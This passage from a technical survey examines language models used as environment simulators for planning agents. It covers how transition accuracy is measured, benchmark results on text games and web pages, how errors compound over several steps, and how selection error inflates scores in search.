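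However, none of the three definitions requires an agent to learn its own model. OpenAI allows a model to be "given or learned", and Moerland and colleagues allow it to be "known or learned". AlphaZero, for example, received the rules of its games from its programmers. The objection also doesn't apply to every web agent, since Chae and colleagues trained their simulator on page changes from the sites where they tested it. Even a frozen language model can benefit from experience. Li and colleagues describe an agent that explores a new environment, summarises what it observes as rules of cause and effect, and adds these rules to its later prompts.

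A pretrained simulator resembles a known model, such as the rules of chess, in that the agent receives it ready-made, but it can be wrong, like a learned model. Moerland and colleagues point out that methods with a learned model usually have to allow for uncertainty, while methods with a known model can ignore it. Methods that use a language model as the simulator need to allow for it too. OpenAI also warns that an agent can exploit errors in a learned model by choosing actions that work well in the model but badly in reality. The same can happen with a pretrained simulator, because a search favours the action with the best predicted result, even if the prediction is wrong.

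### One language model in three roles

Another objection is that a single language model often proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them, so it may seem artificial to call just one of these jobs "the model of the environment".

The definitions concern what a component does, so an agent can count as model-based even if its world model and planner share weights. Moerland and colleagues include methods that train the model and the planning process together as one system, which they call implicit model-based reinforcement learning. Hu and Shu treat the language model as a "backend" that can implement different parts of an agent. Their agent model consists of goals, beliefs about the current situation, a world model and a planning process. Reasoning via Planning is one of their examples.

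A practical check for whether an agent is model-based is whether someone can replace its simulator without changing its policy. Gu and colleagues did this with WebDreamer, replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Dreamer-7B as the simulator.

Yang and colleagues object to the separation for a different reason. They argue that a world model should also propose actions, since knowing how an environment works helps find useful ones. If the world model can also judge whether a sequence of actions completes the task, it can make decisions without a separate policy or evaluator. For a short task, a program could list every possible sequence and have the model check each one, although this would be very inefficient.

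A component that also proposes actions could count as a simulator, but this stretches the term, because proposing useful actions requires knowing the goal and simulating doesn't. Yang and colleagues also found that performance tended to be less stable when models had to combine several functions. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 31 text environments, with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key.

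### The language model or the whole agent?

A third objection is that "model-based" describes the whole agent, not the language model inside it. This is largely correct. Moerland and colleagues define their categories as classes of algorithms, and OpenAI applies "model-based" to algorithms and methods. In WebDreamer's experiments, GPT-4o powered both the reactive agent, which was not model-based, and the agent that simulated each click, which was.

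This fits the definition by van Duijn and colleagues, who count the scaffold as part of an agentic language model. A sentence such as "GPT-4o is model-based" leaves out the scaffold, which determines whether the agent is model-based.

The first section left agents that predict outcomes within their own reasoning as a borderline case. If their choice of action really depends on those predictions, they fit the textbook definition, and most of the planning takes place inside the language model. Someone looking only at the scaffold would see one query and one action, and would think the agent was reactive.

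## How accurate are the simulated transitions?

An agent can count as model-based even if its simulator is usually wrong. Published accuracy figures for language models range from near zero to over 99%, depending on the environment, whether the model has trained on it, and what the researchers count as a correct prediction.

### What counts as a correct prediction

Suppose a player in a text game turns on a tap above an empty cup. In the real game, the tap runs and the cup fills with water. The simulator predicts the running tap but leaves the cup empty.

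*Exact match* counts this prediction as a failure because the whole predicted state has to equal the real one. The measure is easy to compute, but it also rejects correct predictions that use different words.

*Partial match* gives credit for the tap. A common version is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted changes that really happened) with recall (the share of real changes that the simulator predicted):

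F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

Here precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so F1 is about 0.67. Partial credit can be too generous, because a nearly correct page may omit the one product the agent is looking for. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a training method, BehR, that guards against this. It compares a fixed agent's probability of taking the recorded next action after seeing the predicted page with its probability after seeing the real one.

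Web pages are hard to score by either kind of matching. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebWorld* that comparing the structure of two pages gives every simulator a low score, because web code varies so much. Comparing the wording barely separates good simulators from bad ones when the change is complex. Many researchers therefore use a second language model as a judge, which can recognise a paraphrase but makes its own mistakes.

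These measures usually cover a single step from a true state. In a longer rollout, the simulator has to continue from its own predictions. The most practical test of a rollout is to let an agent complete a task inside the simulator, then replay its actions in the real environment and see whether the task succeeds. A replay can succeed even if some predicted descriptions were wrong, as long as the actions still work.

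### GPT-4 as a simulator of text games

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides the historical baseline. Its benchmark, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday tasks and elementary science, such as mixing paint or heating bath water. A program collected the transitions by following a winning playthrough of each game and trying every valid action at each step. The test used a sample of 2,954 transitions, chosen so that common verbs would not dominate.

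Each state is a structured list of every object in the game, about ten on average, with properties such as temperature and location. GPT-4 had to write the new state given the true current state, the action, and one or two worked examples from another game. Most versions of the test also included the rules of the game being simulated.

Wang and colleagues separated the direct effects of an action, such as the tap turning on, from changes the environment makes by itself, such as water filling the cup. The table shows GPT-4's best exact-match accuracy for each, across six combinations of rules and output format.

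| What GPT-4 had to predict | When something changes | When nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Changes the environment makes by itself | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both at once | 59.9% | 73.9% |

The combined figure of 59.9% can be higher than the 49.7% above it because many actions have only direct effects. Picking up an apple, for example, causes no further changes.

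GPT-4 needed the rules most for changes that the environment makes by itself. Without the rules, it predicted at most 24.4% of these changes correctly. With the rules in the prompt, it still got half of the changes wrong, so its errors came partly from failing to apply the rules, not just from missing knowledge. Rules that GPT-4 wrote from the game's code worked about as well as rules written by human experts.

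GPT-4 was much better at tracking the player's progress. With rules in the prompt, it correctly predicted the score and whether the game had ended in up to 92.1% of cases. A search program could therefore get a reasonable reward estimate from such a simulator even when many object properties are wrong, although in this test GPT-4 received the true new state before judging progress.

GPT-4 got properties wrong by setting them to incorrect values or by leaving them unchanged when they should have changed. It handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic (such as temperature), common sense (such as the aperture of a camera) or scientific knowledge. When GPT-4 predicted direct effects and environmental changes in one reply, it often omitted environmental changes, including some that it got right in a separate query. A scaffold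 could reduce these omissions by asking for the two kinds of change separately, but this would require another query.

Four of the authors also made predictions on the five games where GPT-4 had been least accurate at direct effects. They scored 80% on average, against 49% for GPT-4. The team had tried to select equal numbers of transitions that GPT-4 had got right and wrong, so the 49% doesn't measure its general ability, but people could predict many of the transitions it missed. In a game about taking photographs, people scored 83% and GPT-4 scored zero. In a game about clean energy, people scored only 50%.

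### How errors build up over several steps

If a simulator predicts each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that it predicts n consecutive steps correctly is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Ten steps all correct | Fifty steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 77.1% | 7% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

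Wang and colleagues make the calculation for 59.9% accuracy per step over ten steps and conclude that a simulator with modest accuracy per step has limited practical use. The table also shows that a simulator with 99% accuracy per step still makes at least one error in 39% of its fifty-step rollouts.

Predictions are independent if getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose a simulator gets every step right in nine games and every step wrong in a tenth game. Its average accuracy is 90%, so the formula gives a 35% chance of ten correct steps in a row, but 90% of its ten-step rollouts are entirely correct. GPT-4's errors were clustered to some extent, since a game that depends on temperature would cause repeated mistakes and a game about opening boxes might not.

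The formula can also overestimate accuracy. Accuracy may fall as a rollout gets longer, because the simulator has more history to track or because the search has reached an unusual situation. Wang and colleagues always gave GPT-4 the true previous state, so their results don't show how it would continue from a state that already contained an error.

Some errors in a rollout are harmless. A wrong water temperature doesn't matter if the task is to photograph the bath, and a later action may overwrite the wrong value. WebDreamer avoids compounding errors in its main experiments because each prediction starts from a real page.

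### Training a simulator on recorded transitions

Later work greatly raised single-step accuracy in some environments by training models on recorded transitions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in five text environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks, SciWorld of simple science experiments, and TextWorld of text adventures. WebShop is the simulated store from earlier sections, and StableToolBench contains requests to software tools and the tools' responses.

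For the first four environments, the team had GPT-4o attempt the tasks and recorded both successful and failed attempts, collecting 40,000 playthroughs for each of the first three and 70,000 for WebShop. StableToolBench already had 160,000 public examples. The team then trained two small open models to predict the environment's next response from the history and the latest action. The table gives exact-match accuracy for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, and for two much larger models that had only three worked examples in the prompt.

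| Environment | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 67.1% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 49.4% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 44.3% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 65.9% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The 99% figures are less impressive than they look because the simulator in ALFWorld and SciWorld received a full description of the starting situation. That description includes things the player doesn't see, possibly even the contents of closed drawers. If so, the simulator could easily predict what the player would find on opening a drawer, while an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to guess.

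Exact match also rewards a model for reproducing the environment's wording. GPT-5 scored only 13.1% on SciWorld without examples and 49.4% with three. Three examples can't have taught it much science, so they presumably taught it how SciWorld phrases its responses. Some of the trained model's advantage probably also comes from learning the phrasing. The zeros for StableToolBench largely reflect differences in wording too, since the tools' responses are long and open-ended. Measured by word overlap, the trained model scores an F1 of 79% there.

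The amount of training data needed depended on the environment. Accuracy in ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld stopped improving at around 20,000 playthroughs, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as larger ones. Accuracy in WebShop improved up to about 70,000 playthroughs, and accuracy in StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 examples. When there was little data for each environment, training on several together usually helped.

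In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) returned to the text games that GPT-4 had failed to simulate reliably. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the predictions of a much larger one. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several predictions for each transition and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. One version gave a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matched the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and a second used a reward tailored to the structure of the games.

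| Simulator | When something changes | When nothing changes | All transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.1% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| After imitation | 24.2% | 38.9% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, simple reward | 33.1% | 73.6% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, tailored reward | 33.8% | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 73.9% | 64.8% |

The best trained version is right only a third of the time on transitions that change the state, which are the ones that matter for planning. GPT-4's 51.6% is not its best result, since it reached 59.9% when it wrote out the full state. The trained model nearly equals GPT-4 in the last column, and Wu and colleagues describe the two as rivals in overall performance. But judging from the totals, about 59% of the test transitions change nothing, so a program that always returned the old state would score about 59%, higher than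 the model with the simple reward.

Training therefore produced nearly perfect predictions in ALFWorld and poor ones in these games. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. The ALFWorld model was about five times as large, and it had to predict only the text a player would see, while the text games require the model to predict a complete list of object properties.

### Do plans from the simulator work in reality?

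*From Word to World* also tests whole tasks. An agent first attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, which gives its real success rate. It then attempts them inside the simulator, where every response is a prediction. The researchers replay the actions from the simulated attempts in the real environment and count the successes. The consistency ratio is

consistency ratio = success rate of replayed actions / success rate in the real environment.

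A ratio of 1 means planning in the simulator works as well as acting in the real environment. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent does better in the simulator. Across seven agents, the trained Qwen2.5-7B simulator had an overall ratio of 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

The ratio is not the same as the share of simulated successes that also succeed in reality, as four of the individual results show.

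| Environment and agent | Real success | Success in the simulator | Success when replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o | 58.0% | 55.9% | 57.4% | 0.99 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 |
| TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 0.71 |
| WebShop, GPT-4o | 29.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4-turbo has an almost perfect ratio in SciWorld, even though more than a quarter of the attempts that succeeded in the simulator must have failed when replayed. The simulator overestimated success, but the agent solved enough tasks in it to offset these failures. In TextWorld, every attempt by GPT-4o-mini succeeded in the simulator but 31% failed in the real environment, so a search program relying on the simulator would have had no indication that any would fail.

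On WebShop, by contrast, GPT-4o's success rate fell only slightly, from 17.4% in the simulator to 16.5% in the replay. The ratio is low, at 0.56, mainly because GPT-4o bought the right product less often in the simulator than in the real store. The store returns a different list of products for every search, and the simulator has to invent that list. When the researchers started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1.

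The simulator had evidently learned how the store's pages work but not everything the store sells. It therefore seems sensible for a shopping agent to run the search for real, which is normally harmless, and simulate only the steps that follow.

These results also show that exact match can be a poor predictor of whether a whole plan succeeds. The TextWorld simulator has a lower exact-match accuracy than the WebShop simulator (70.6% against 79.1%) but a much higher consistency ratio (0.92 against 0.67). At 70.6% per step, the compounding formula gives only a 3% chance of ten correct steps. Many of TextWorld's apparent errors must therefore be differences in wording or in details that the plan doesn't need, but a made-up product in WebShop can make the whole attempt fail.

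Accuracy also depends on the agent's behaviour. In one SciWorld experiment, a simulator trained only on 4,000 playthroughs by GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A simulator trained on the same number of playthroughs from four different agents had a ratio of 0.81 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini solves only about 13% of these tasks, so the exact figures are shaky. But the gap makes sense, because a weak agent takes actions that a strong one wouldn't, and a simulator trained only on the strong agent has seen few examples of what happens next. Tree search has the same difficulty with any agent, because it deliberately explores actions that look unpromising.

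### The frontier models of 2026

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including most of the leading ones from 2026, on 1,632 items from programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item contains the history of an interaction and one final action, and the model must predict how the environment responds. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the actions in the actual software. Fixed rules grade the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest.

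GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 26.4% and Qwen 3.8 Max at 25.3%. There were 631 items that no model solved. Claude Opus 5.5 would probably have ranked higher if its provider's safeguards had not blocked 675 items, mostly as a precaution against cyber misuse. It was right on about 45% of the items it answered, although those may have been easier than the rest.

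Saban and colleagues designed each item to test a particular skill and discarded items that a model could solve without that skill. More than half of the items run on small programs the team wrote, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about familiar software. The scores on these items therefore don't mean that simulators have become worse since GPT-4.

The 20 models scored much lower on actions that change something they don't name than on actions that only return information. For example, if an agent deletes a member from a library's database, the database might also cancel that member's reservations, which the action doesn't name. The models averaged 5.1% on items with this kind of side effect and 43.5% on items where the action returns information without changing anything. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern of errors in 2024, and Li and colleagues' survey cites a study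 of company software that found a similar weakness with hidden side effects.

The 5.1% probably exaggerates the weakness, because 945 of the 977 items with unnamed effects are also long artificial sequences in which the deciding fact often comes near the beginning. The models may be failing to work out the side effects, losing track of an early detail, or both. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.5% of the 952 items that combine unnamed effects with a deciding event more than 40 turns earlier, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%. Most of its lead over Grok 4.6 comes from these items.

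Just over half of the wrong answers contained at least one incorrect value. Another 23% had no incorrect value but left out fields or added unsupported ones. An agent would have trouble detecting an incorrect value, because a response with a wrong value in the right format looks just like a correct one.

The two specialised simulators in the test scored below most of the general models. Qwen-AgentWorld, trained on seven kinds of agent environment, scored 14.5%, and a simulator from Saban's own company scored 5.2%. Training on recorded transitions clearly helps in the environments they came from, as with ALFWorld, but these results give little reason to expect it to help in unfamiliar ones.

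### Fidelity on web pages

GlobeBench has no web-page category, and as of October 2026 there is no known test of how accurately 2026 frontier models simulate web pages. The available results cover older general models and small simulators built for the web.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (September 2026) has the most direct comparison. It uses its training task as a test. A judge uses the simulator's description to pick the real next page out of two, so guessing would score 50%.

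| Simulator | Correct page identified |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write the full next page | 47.8% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the matching task | 80.8% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing, but its predictions weren't necessarily false, since an accurate description that fits both pages gets no credit. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 13 points higher, which suggests that the score depends heavily on which details a model includes. The highest-scoring simulator had an advantage because the researchers trained it with the same judge and on the same group of websites. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, its lead over Dreamer-7B shrank from six points to three.

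Accuracy varies between sites. WebWorld-8B reached 79% on the shopping site but only 54% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. An average across sites can therefore hide poor accuracy on one of them.

Xiao and colleagues tested WebWorld on their own benchmark, which uses two scores from a language-model judge. For the factuality score, the judge rates whether the predicted page shows the correct effect of the action. For the "Web Turing" score, the judge compares a real page with a simulated one and picks which is real. WebWorld performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from 2025. Only the factuality score measures accuracy, because a page can look real and still show the wrong result.

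WebWorld's training data excludes every transition in which nothing visible changed. Xiao and colleagues removed these because slow connections and failed page loads can cause them. The filter removes faulty recordings, but also real cases in which a click does nothing. The simulator may therefore predict too often that an action had an effect.

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test on web pages. Their simulator lists the individual items that an action changes, and each predicted item counts as correct only if it matches the real one exactly. Reinforcement learning raised the F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%, and precision from 49.0% to 72.8%. Even after this training, about 27% of the predicted changes did not exactly match the real ones. The experiment used only shorter examples, to save memory, and longer pages may well be harder.

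*R-WoM* (2025) tests general models in two ways. In the first test, the model reads the current page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one with similar wording, and must pick the real one. In the second, it writes a plan for a whole task, and the researchers compare it with tutorials that describe the correct procedure. According to Li and colleagues' survey, models score above 75% on the first test but rarely above 65% on the second.

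A score of 75% on a two-way choice is weaker than it sounds, because a model could reach it by identifying the right page half the time and guessing otherwise. Recognising a page is also easier than describing it in advance. The survey treats the lower score for full plans as a sign that errors compound over several steps. That may be true, but the score could also be lower because writing a procedure is harder than choosing between two pages.

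### Predicting only the differences

Training can improve a simulator, and so can a scaffold that changes what the model has to write. On web pages, Chae and colleagues' agent did better when its simulator predicted only what an action changes. Consistent with this, training Qwen3-8B to write complete pages lowered its score on the matching test from 62.9% to 47.8%.

Predicting differences had mixed results in the text games. Wang and colleagues found that, with rules written by human experts, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.9% when nothing changed, but lowered it from 59.9% to 51.6% when something did. With rules written by GPT-4, accuracy when something changed was nearly the same, rising from 59.0% to 59.5%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could already reproduce the full format correctly, so listing differences saved little work and made the required output more complicated.

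This fits the survey by Li and colleagues, who conclude that full states suit compact environments such as text games. Neither format fixes a model's errors about what an action does.

### Giving the simulator documentation

A simulator can also look up how a program works. R-WoM (retrieval-augmented world model) searches a collection of tutorials for passages relevant to the task and puts the best ones in the prompt. If a tutorial lists a setting under the "View" menu, the model no longer has to guess what that menu contains.

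R-WoM also differs from WebDreamer by asking the model to imagine several steps in one long reply. A step-by-step scaffold would send a separate query for each step of each candidate action, so comparing four actions over three steps would take at least 12 queries. Using one long reply reduces the number of queries, but the scaffold can't check or correct one predicted state before the model moves on to the next.

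On OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, the simulations with tutorials stayed useful for up to three steps and then got worse. Documentation describes how a program normally behaves, so it doesn't show what a particular user's folder contains, and it may be out of date. Li and colleagues warn that the retrieved steps can become a poor guide when the current task differs from the one in the tutorial.

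### Writing the simulator as code

A language model can also write a program that computes the transitions instead of predicting them itself. If the program's rules are correct, it avoids some of the errors that GPT-4 made in the text games, such as arithmetic mistakes and failing to update the cup.

The scaffold can check the program against recorded transitions before the agent relies on it. Suppose a game has a stove that heats a pot by 10 degrees per turn, to a maximum of 100. The language model writes a rule that adds 10 degrees but leaves out the maximum. A checking program runs this rule on every recorded transition and compares the results with what happened. The rule is right at 20, 50 and 80 degrees, but predicts 110 where the game recorded 100. The scaffold sends this mismatch back to the language model, which adds the maximum, and the check runs again.

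The check can catch only errors that show up in the recorded transitions. If none of them had included a pot left on the stove long enough to reach 100 degrees, the faulty rule would have passed. The compounding formula also predicts such a program's accuracy poorly, because a rule is either correct every time the search applies it or wrong in the same way every time.

Li and colleagues describe several systems that use code in this way. One of them, Code World Models, translates the written rules of a game into Python and runs Monte Carlo tree search on the result. It played as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro or better in most of the games tested, but that result doesn't show how often the generated code predicts the right state. The similarly named Code World Model is a language model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict what a given program will output, so it simulates code instead of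 using code as the simulator.

Code suits environments with fixed rules that can be stated completely, such as games, databases and many software tools. AutoWebWorld, another system in the survey, extends the idea to websites by representing each site as a finite set of pages with exact rules for moving between them. This makes every transition checkable, but only for websites built from such rules. For an existing online shop, a language model could write code for the basket and checkout after observing enough purchases, but not for search results that depend on the shop's private database.

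## When does a simulation lead to a better choice of action?

An agent simulates several actions to pick one, so its predictions only have to rank the best action first. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose true values are 80 and 100. An agent that estimates them at 20 and 200 is far off on both but still picks the better action. Estimates of 91 and 89 are much closer to the true values but lead the agent to pick the worse action.

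### Two simulators of a hotel site

Suppose a user wants a hotel room for under $150 with free cancellation. The results page lists a "Saver" room at $120 and a "Flex" room at $140. Only the Flex room comes with free cancellation on the real site, so the agent should click that one.

A general language model with no information about this hotel predicts the wrong photos, beds, breakfast and check-in times for both pages, but it predicts from the names that the Flex room allows free cancellation and the Saver room doesn't. A second simulator was trained on this site, where most rooms have free cancellation. It reproduces both pages almost perfectly but adds the usual line about free cancellation to the Saver page. Both rooms then seem to meet the request, so the evaluator ranks the cheaper one higher.

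| Simulator | Details correct | Score for Saver | Score for Flex | Agent clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 4 of 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Flex (right) |
| Trained on the site | 19 of 20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Saver (wrong) |

The trained simulator would score higher on nearly every accuracy measure in the previous section. The general model's mistakes do no harm because they affect both pages about equally. If it imagines a swimming pool at the hotel, both scores may rise, but their order stays the same.

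Accuracy still limits how bad a choice can be. If every score is within ε of the action's true value, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the best action can score at most ε too low and the chosen action at most ε too high. With errors of at most 0.1, the agent always chooses correctly if the best action's true value is more than 0.2 above any other's. The trained simulator fails because its single mistake produces a much larger error in one score.

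When Gu and colleagues were selecting a version of Dreamer-7B, their small web simulator, they directly tested whether simulation ranks correct actions above wrong ones. They collected 141 pages from 44 tasks, and each page had one correct action and an average of two wrong ones. The simulator predicted the result of every action, and WebDreamer's usual evaluator scored the predictions. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the correct action scored at least as high as the wrong one in 87% of correct-wrong pairs. Dreamer-7B reached 89%, and the model it was trained from reached 86%.

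GPT-4o scored 87% even though it did no better than guessing when a judge had to match its descriptions to real pages. But Gu and colleagues count ties as correct, so a simulator that made every action look equally promising would score 100%. They also report a correlation of 0.85 between success on Mind2Web-Live and scores on a stricter version of the test, in which the correct action must rank first, or tie for first, on every page of a task. This suggests that ranking is a good guide to usefulness. However, the five simulators they compared all scored between 21 and 23 tasks out of 44 on the stricter test, which makes them hard to tell apart.

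Better predictions tend to help. The survey by Li and colleagues describes Dyna-Mind, an agent trained to simulate outcomes within its own reasoning. Its developers found that the quality of its simulations correlated strongly with its success on tasks.

### Testing a simulator by the decisions it supports

Yang and colleagues argue that researchers should test simulators on decisions, because some states matter far more than others. In their example, an agent on a grid has to walk along the edge of a cliff to reach its goal. A wrong prediction about a square next to the edge can be fatal, while one about a far corner hardly matters because the agent has no reason to go there.

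Yang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the 31 text games mentioned earlier. For each game, they wrote a program that reliably wins, which gave them plans known to work.

In the main test, the model verifies a plan. If the plan has 20 actions, for example, the real game might run the first 15 and the model simulate the last five. The model passes if it correctly predicts the final score, whether the game has ended and whether the player has won. Accuracy fell as the simulated share of the plan grew, which is consistent with errors building up. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on most games, and its advantage grew with the number of simulated steps.

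Longer plans weren't necessarily harder to verify. The models did well on some long games whose subject they knew and badly on shorter ones that required specialist knowledge. A second test, in which the models had to suggest useful actions, showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's ten suggestions usually included the action from the winning plan, out of about 800 available at each step. But at a few key steps the models almost never suggested the right action. An average over all steps can hide these failures, even though missing one key step may be enough to lose the game.

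Every plan in the verification test works, so the test measures how often a model rejects a good plan but not how often it accepts a bad one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is serious because most of the plans an agent considers during a search are bad. Suppose an agent considers 100 plans, two of which work, and the model accepts both of those and 10% of the others. The model then accepts about 12 plans, only two of which work.

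In a third test, the model planned by itself, choosing an action, predicting the result and continuing from that prediction. The researchers then ran the finished plan in the real game. The model proposed only one action at each step, so this test doesn't show whether comparing several simulated outcomes leads to better choices.

### Looking two or three steps ahead

WebDreamer does compare outcomes. Gu and colleagues tested it with planning horizons of one, two and three steps on their 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, using GPT-4o as the simulator. It beat the reactive agent at every horizon, but its advantage was largest with one step.

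They traced most of the loss to the actions the model proposed during the simulation. After the first predicted page, the policy has to choose an action on a page that exists only as a description. It tended to propose actions that would help with the task, even when the predicted page didn't offer them.

Suppose the user wants an external disk, and the simulator predicts that "Office Products" leads to paper, pens and desks. The policy then proposes a click on "Storage Devices", which isn't on that page, but the simulator still predicts a list of disks. The "Electronics" link leads to a similar list by a route that exists. With a horizon of two, the evaluator compares two lists of disks and has little basis for preferring either link, whereas with a horizon of one it would have compared pens and desks with electronic goods.

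Random errors are more likely to make the agent choose the wrong link when the scores are closer together. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the right link's true score is 0.3 higher than the wrong one's, the agent chooses the right link about 98% of the time. If the extra simulated step shrinks that lead to 0.1, the agent chooses correctly only about 76% of the time, even though the scores are no noisier.

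Reasoning via Planning could look many moves ahead in Blocksworld partly because ordinary code listed the legal moves, so the model couldn't use an illegal one. A web scaffold could likewise reject a click on an element that the predicted page doesn't contain. This would be difficult in WebDreamer because its simulator describes only what changes and doesn't list all the elements on the new page.

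WebDreamer also has less need to simulate far ahead because it replans after every real step. The second and third simulated steps matter only if they change which first action it chooses. An agent that looks one step ahead can still complete a ten-click task if each useful click leads to a page that looks promising.

A short simulation has trouble identifying a useful action that looks no better than the others at first, as in the block puzzle from the section on Reasoning via Planning. Looking further ahead helps most in such cases, but only if the later predictions are accurate enough to reveal the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that simulating a second step on desktop software made little difference to WebDreamer's success rate.

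### Why the best score is usually too high

Comparing more actions at each step also has a cost, even if the simulator and evaluator have no overall bias. Suppose every candidate is truly worth 0.5, and each score has an independent random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent picks the candidate with the highest score, which is usually one whose error happened to be large and positive. The winner's expected score is

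0.5 + 0.1 · mₙ,

where mₙ is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five candidates mₙ is about 1.16, so the winner's expected score is about 0.62. For 20 candidates mₙ is about 1.87 and the expected score is about 0.69. The winner is still worth only 0.5. This overrating of the winner is a *selection error*.

In that example the agent loses nothing, because all the candidates are equally good. In practice some are better than others, and a wider search is more likely to include a very good one. The table adds a case in which the true values also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

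| | Best of 5: score | Best of 5: true value | Best of 20: score | Best of 20: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates worth 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Candidates truly differ | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

When the candidates differ, searching among 20 instead of five raises the actual value of the chosen action from 0.58 to 0.63. But the search's own score for that action rises twice as much, from 0.66 to 0.76, so judging the search by its scores would overestimate the benefit of widening it.

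A wider search can also make the choice worse if the simulator is less reliable for some actions than for others, because the less reliable scores are more likely to be much too high. Suppose one familiar action is worth 0.6 and always receives that score, while the unfamiliar alternatives are worth 0.5 and their scores have the same random error as before. With five unfamiliar actions, at least one scores above 0.6 about 58% of the time, and the agent wrongly chooses an unfamiliar action. With 20, this happens about 97% of the time.

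Averaging several predictions reduces the problem. If the scaffold simulates and scores each unfamiliar action four times, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation falls by half. The agent then makes the wrong choice 37% of the time with 20 unfamiliar actions and 11% with five. However, averaging can't remove an error that the model repeats in every sample, such as predicting that every room on a hotel site has free cancellation.

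Filtering out irrelevant actions first, as WebDreamer does, also gives bad actions fewer chances of a lucky score.

Tree search is more prone to selection error than a one-step comparison because it considers many more outcomes. With three actions in every state, a search compares three outcomes if it looks one step ahead and 27 if it looks three steps ahead. If every outcome has a true value of 0.5 and the errors are as before, the expected score of the highest-scoring outcome rises from about 0.58 to 0.70. Reasoning via Planning is especially prone to this error in mathematics and logic, where it values an action by the best path found so far.

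More computing power helps only up to a point if the simulator stays the same. A larger search finds more good plans, but it also finds more plans that score well only because the simulator is wrong. The search can't distinguish the two without real observations. If the agent regularly reaches pages that are worse than predicted, that is evidence that it is choosing overrated actions, and the scaffold could rely less on the simulator.

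### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent can also use a simulator to check a single action it already intends to take. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues tested this in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task. Before the agent checked out, their trained simulator predicted whether the purchase would succeed. The agent bought the item only if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The table shows the success rates of four of the seven agents by the number of checks allowed.

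| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose by 5.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 19%. The percentages are consistent with about 109 shopping tasks, so the gain amounts to roughly six more successful purchases. All seven agents did better with checks than without, at every limit tested. The stronger agents gained only a few points, perhaps because they made fewer mistakes for the simulator to catch.

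The simulator was useful here although it reproduced whole shopping trips poorly. The agent had already found a real product before the check, so the simulator only had to predict whether that product matched the request. Its training data also included whether each recorded purchase had succeeded, which an ordinary shop wouldn't reveal. Some of the gain may therefore come from training the simulator to evaluate purchases, and the experiment has no version that evaluates a purchase without simulating it.

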